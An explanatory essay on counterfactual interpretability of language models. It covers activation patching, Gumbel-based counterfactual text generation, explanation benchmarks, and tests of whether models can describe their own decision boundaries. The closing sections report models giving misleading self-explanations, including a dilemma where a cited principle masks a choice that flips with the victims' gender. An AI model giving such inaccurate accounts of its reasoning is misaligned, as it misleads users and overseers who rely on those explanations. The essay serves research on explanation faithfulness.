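Joshi and colleagues say that third-rung claims about language models "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision", meaning data in which researchers know exactly what changed. In their example, a model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the counterfactual question is what it would have answered if its fifth-layer activations had been those for "The Colosseum is in". They say activation patching carries out only the middle step of Pearl's three-step procedure, because it lacks a structural causal model with which to infer the background factors and predict the result.

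That seems too pessimistic for this question. The network is itself a structural causal model, and the researchers have all its equations. On Karimi's account, its only background factors are the input and any randomness. The input is recorded, and nothing random happens before the model has computed its probabilities for the next word. Researchers can therefore rerun the same prompt with the Colosseum activations swapped in at the fifth layer and read off the answer, which no experiment on a patient could do.

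In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) likewise defends counterfactual methods on the ground that researchers control every step of a neural network's computation.

Claims about concepts are harder to verify. "Had the model not thought the review was sarcastic, it would have called it positive" doesn't specify which activations to change. Researchers have to decide which activations amount to thinking that a review is sarcastic and what values they would otherwise have had, and the resulting patch may change several concepts at once. Rerunning the model shows what the patch does, but not whether it matches the description. Joshi and colleagues' demand for controlled data applies most strongly to these claims.

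### Causes that single changes miss

A researcher who can run any counterfactual may still choose the wrong ones. In Mueller's example of patching, a model continues "The manager" with "is". The researcher takes an activation from a run on "The managers", puts it into the first run, and measures how far the model's preference shifts towards "are". A small shift does not prove that this activation plays no part in choosing the verb.

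Removing components one at a time can miss causes when two components do the same job. Suppose two components each add 1 to a third, whose activation can't go above 1. With both active, removing either leaves the third at 1, so the search finds no cause. The same problem arises when an applicant has both a low credit score and a default, and either is enough for rejection. One remedy is to test components in groups, but a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and over 166 million groups of three.

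Mueller also recommends the reverse, switching on inactive components. If both components start at 0, switching on either one raises the third from 0 to 1, so this test finds both causes.

Backup components raise a related problem. Researchers have found parts of language models that take over only when another part stops working. Ablating the backup changes nothing while the main part works, so researchers have to ablate the main part first to discover the backup.

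Mueller's second problem is that dependence isn't always transitive. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but the hiker doesn't survive because of the boulder. In a network, component A might add 1 to B and subtract 1 from C, while the output is B + C. The output depends on B, and B depends on A, yet removing A leaves the output unchanged.

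An earlier study of how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists searched only for components that affected the final answer. It found a feature in the third layer that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing leading into that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the outcome to explain. Features in the first layers detected individual numbers, those in later layers detected lists of numbers, and those in even later layers detected increasing sequences. A graph that included every local dependence, however, would be too large to read.

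These warnings are partly theoretical. Mueller notes that backup components are well documented, but that nobody had yet shown that large language models contain truly redundant causes that are active at the same time. When several components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so removing one component still makes a measurable difference.

### Keeping the same luck

Rerunning a prompt shows what probabilities a language model would have computed, but not what it would have written. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate routine called a sampler draws one at random according to those probabilities.

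In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that writes that its favourite colour is blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. They ask what it would have written next had it written "purple" instead. If one changes the word and lets the model continue, it might thank the user for asking. But it might also have done so if one had kept "blue" and sampled the rest again, so comparing the two texts mixes the effect of the new word with the effect of new random draws. With the original random draws, the model might have written that purple is the colour of lavender.

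To keep the luck the same, one needs a sampler that separates it from the probabilities. Chatzi and colleagues use one that gives each token $k$ a random number $u_k$ from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution and picks

$$\arg\max_k \,(\log p_k + u_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the token's probability. This picks each token exactly as often as its probability requires. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4, and their random numbers are 0.3 and 0.5. A's total is −0.51 + 0.3 = −0.21, and B's is −0.92 + 0.5 = −0.42, so the sampler picks A. If an edit earlier in the text reverses the probabilities, the same random numbers give A −0.62 and B −0.01, and the sampler picks B. If the edit instead raises A to 0.7, A wins again. With this sampler, a token that wins once always wins again unless its probability falls relative to some other token's.

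Chatzi and colleagues store the random number generator's state at every step because reusing the same seed isn't enough. If the model continues from its prompt plus half of its old reply and the generator restarts from that seed, the first new token gets the random number originally used for the reply's first token.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, reconstruct possible random numbers for texts where nobody recorded the originals. At each position they draw a total for the chosen token, draw totals for all the others on the condition that they are lower, and subtract each token's log-probability. The result is a set of random numbers that could have produced the text. This is the first step of Pearl's procedure, and it changes the counterfactual probabilities. If we know only that the sampler picked A when A had probability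 0.6 and B had 0.4, the chance that it would have picked B with the probabilities reversed is 1/3. With newly drawn random numbers, the chance would be 0.6.

However, the third-rung answer depends on the sampler. A sampler could draw a number between 0 and 1 and assign the first part of that range to the most likely token. Token A would then have the range from 0 to 0.6 before the edit and B would have it afterward, so any draw that gave A would now give B.

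| Sampler | Chance of B with fresh luck | Chance of B, given that the sampler originally picked A |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 60% | 33% |
| Likeliest token first | 60% | 100% |

Nobody could tell the two samplers apart from any amount of their text, so this is the kind of case Dawid objected to. But a company that runs a language model can look up which sampler it uses, whereas nobody can look up how a patient would have responded to a drug. The difficulty remains for texts of unknown origin. Ravfogel and colleagues choose the Gumbel version mainly because it is simple and has a long history in models of human choice. If the software drew its tokens another way, the numbers they infer describe a process that never took place.

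They used the method to look for side effects of editing a model. One edit was meant to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had mentioned the Louvre and Paris, and worked out what the edited model would have written with the same random draws. Only 54.6% of the new versions put the Louvre in Rome. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founding moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope. This editing technique was the most precise they tested, but it still changed unrelated sentences that began with words from Wikipedia by 10–15%.

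Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, who reaches for treasure and loses everything. When they changed her name to Maeve and reused the random values from the original sampling, the story began identically but ended with her reunited with a lost love. Across 4,000 altered replies to real users' questions, reusing the random values produced texts closer to the originals than sampling with new ones did.

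They also had the model invent 114 people for a census and then changed each person's sex. Most of the men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most of the women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. The invented men and women had the same median income, so comparing the two groups would have missed this. As the Captain Maeve story shows, even an irrelevant change can send a text in a new direction, so the pattern across the group is better evidence of bias than any single counterfactual. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the same idea to students' writing, and uses the recovered random numbers to control how closely a new text resembles the original.

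### Explanations tested against known answers

Many explanations of language models concern concepts such as a job applicant's gender or experience, which can affect a text in many places. To test such an explanation, one needs to know what the model would have done with a text that differed in that concept.

*CEBaB* (2022) was the first dataset built to test explanations of language models with human-written counterfactuals. People rewrote short restaurant reviews to change one of four concepts, and researchers compared the change each explanation predicted with the actual change in the model's output. Many popular methods did no better than finding another review with the desired concept. But the rewrites show only how a person would edit a review, which may differ from what its author would have written had the meal been different.

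Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid this problem by simulating the people who write the texts. One of their three datasets consists of personal statements from job applicants. A structural causal model first generates each applicant's characteristics. Gender, for example, affects education and work experience, which affect how good a candidate the person is. GPT-4o, with its randomness switched off, then writes the statement from these characteristics, an invented persona and a template. To create a counterfactual, they change one characteristic, keep the background factors the same, recompute everything that depends on the changed characteristic, and have GPT-4o write the statement again with the same persona and template.

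They tested eight explanation methods on five models, which ranged from small classifiers to GPT-4o. These are average results for explanations of single predictions. An error of 0 is perfect. The last column shows how often a method correctly judged which of two changes would have the larger effect:

| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Find a similar text, using a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 74% |
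| Find a text with similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 69% |
| Find a similar text, using a general-purpose network | 0.49 | 65% |
| Have a language model write the counterfactual | 0.55 | 49% |

Counterfactuals written by a language model got the order right about as often as guessing, although on *CEBaB* they had beaten the methods that look for similar texts. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how people edit short reviews, which is what *CEBaB* rewarded. The new test rewards predicting how a change spreads through the causal model.

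The test therefore concerns changes to the person as well as to the file. A language model asked to write the statement of an applicant of another gender has to guess how gender affects education and career. Methods that search for real examples can take these effects from the data, but this advantage may not hold where there are few similar examples. Toker and colleagues also make clear that the causal models are plausible inventions rather than facts about society.

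The paper reports that race, gender and age affected the predictions of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which had no training on these datasets, less than those of the models trained on them, and suggests that the developers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 intended this. The finding holds for the job applications, but in the dataset about violence against nurses, race had a larger effect on GPT-4o's predictions than on those of any other model tested, and larger than its simulated effect on violence.

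### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

A language model can also explain its own predictions. If a model predicts that a patient has heart disease, the doctor could ask what would have changed the prediction. The model might answer that it would have predicted a low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. This is a claim about the model, so the doctor can check it by entering the same case with that blood pressure in a new conversation.

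*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) ran this check on seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3. The models predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four features. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so the researchers could get a model's prediction for every one and find the true closest counterfactual.

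When asked for any counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it usually changed the input much more than necessary. To turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest possible house in 46% of cases, with the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Such a counterfactual is correct but tells the user almost nothing about where the model's prediction changes.

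When they asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36% on average. The results for o3, the strongest of the seven at comparing distances, show the two kinds of failure. Here overshoot is the extra distance beyond the closest counterfactual, as a share of the largest distance between any two cases:

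| Task | Average overshoot when asked for any change | Average overshoot when asked for the smallest, if it worked | Found a closest counterfactual when asked for the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 16% | 2% | 26.2% |
| House prices | 42% | 1% | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 50% | 2% | 17.5% |

The researchers checked whether the failures had simpler explanations. Poor distance measurement seems unlikely, since o3 picked the closest of four houses in all 1,000 trials. Wording didn't explain most of Llama 3.3 70B's failures, because 91% of its failed counterfactuals still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. In 30 samples of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answers and treated the task as a puzzle about some other model. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

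All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The result counts against relying on a model's account of itself, but not against counterfactual explanations in general. The researchers found the closest counterfactual for every case by running the models, as an ordinary search method would.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

An explanation that doesn't mention any particular counterfactual may still help a reader work some out. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed testing explanations for this property, which it called counterfactual simulatability. A person reads a model's answer and explanation, then infers what the model would say about other inputs. A good explanation should be general, so that the person can draw conclusions about many different inputs, and precise, so that these conclusions are right.

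A reader might predict well without the explanation, though. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure how much the explanation adds:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If a reader is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, or 30% of it.

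The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Except in the moral dilemmas, the paired cases came from real data and differed in at most two features. Five language models, some of which were also among the 18, acted as the readers. Every model's explanations helped the readers, with gains from 11% to 36.5%. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack.

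This fits the failures in the earlier study. A doctor who learns that a model relied heavily on age can guess that a much younger patient would get a different prediction, without knowing the age at which the prediction changes. The useful part of such an explanation may be closer to a feature attribution than to a counterfactual. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a similar before-and-after test to compare models' own rationales with feature attributions put into words.

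Some explanations made readers' predictions worse. In 5–15% of cases, all five readers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.1% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between doing nothing, which would let a car kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to do nothing, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

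The wider results don't suggest that misleading explanations usually come from a model hiding a bias, although that example looks like such a case. In the income task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two people differed in education, but no more common when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne, Kang and colleagues think that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter most to the task.

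The readers in this study were language models, which may notice different things than people do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs the before-and-after test with human readers as well. A user with access to the model doesn't need to predict its answer to a single altered question, because asking takes a few seconds. Explanations matter more to people who can't query the model, or who don't yet know which questions to ask.
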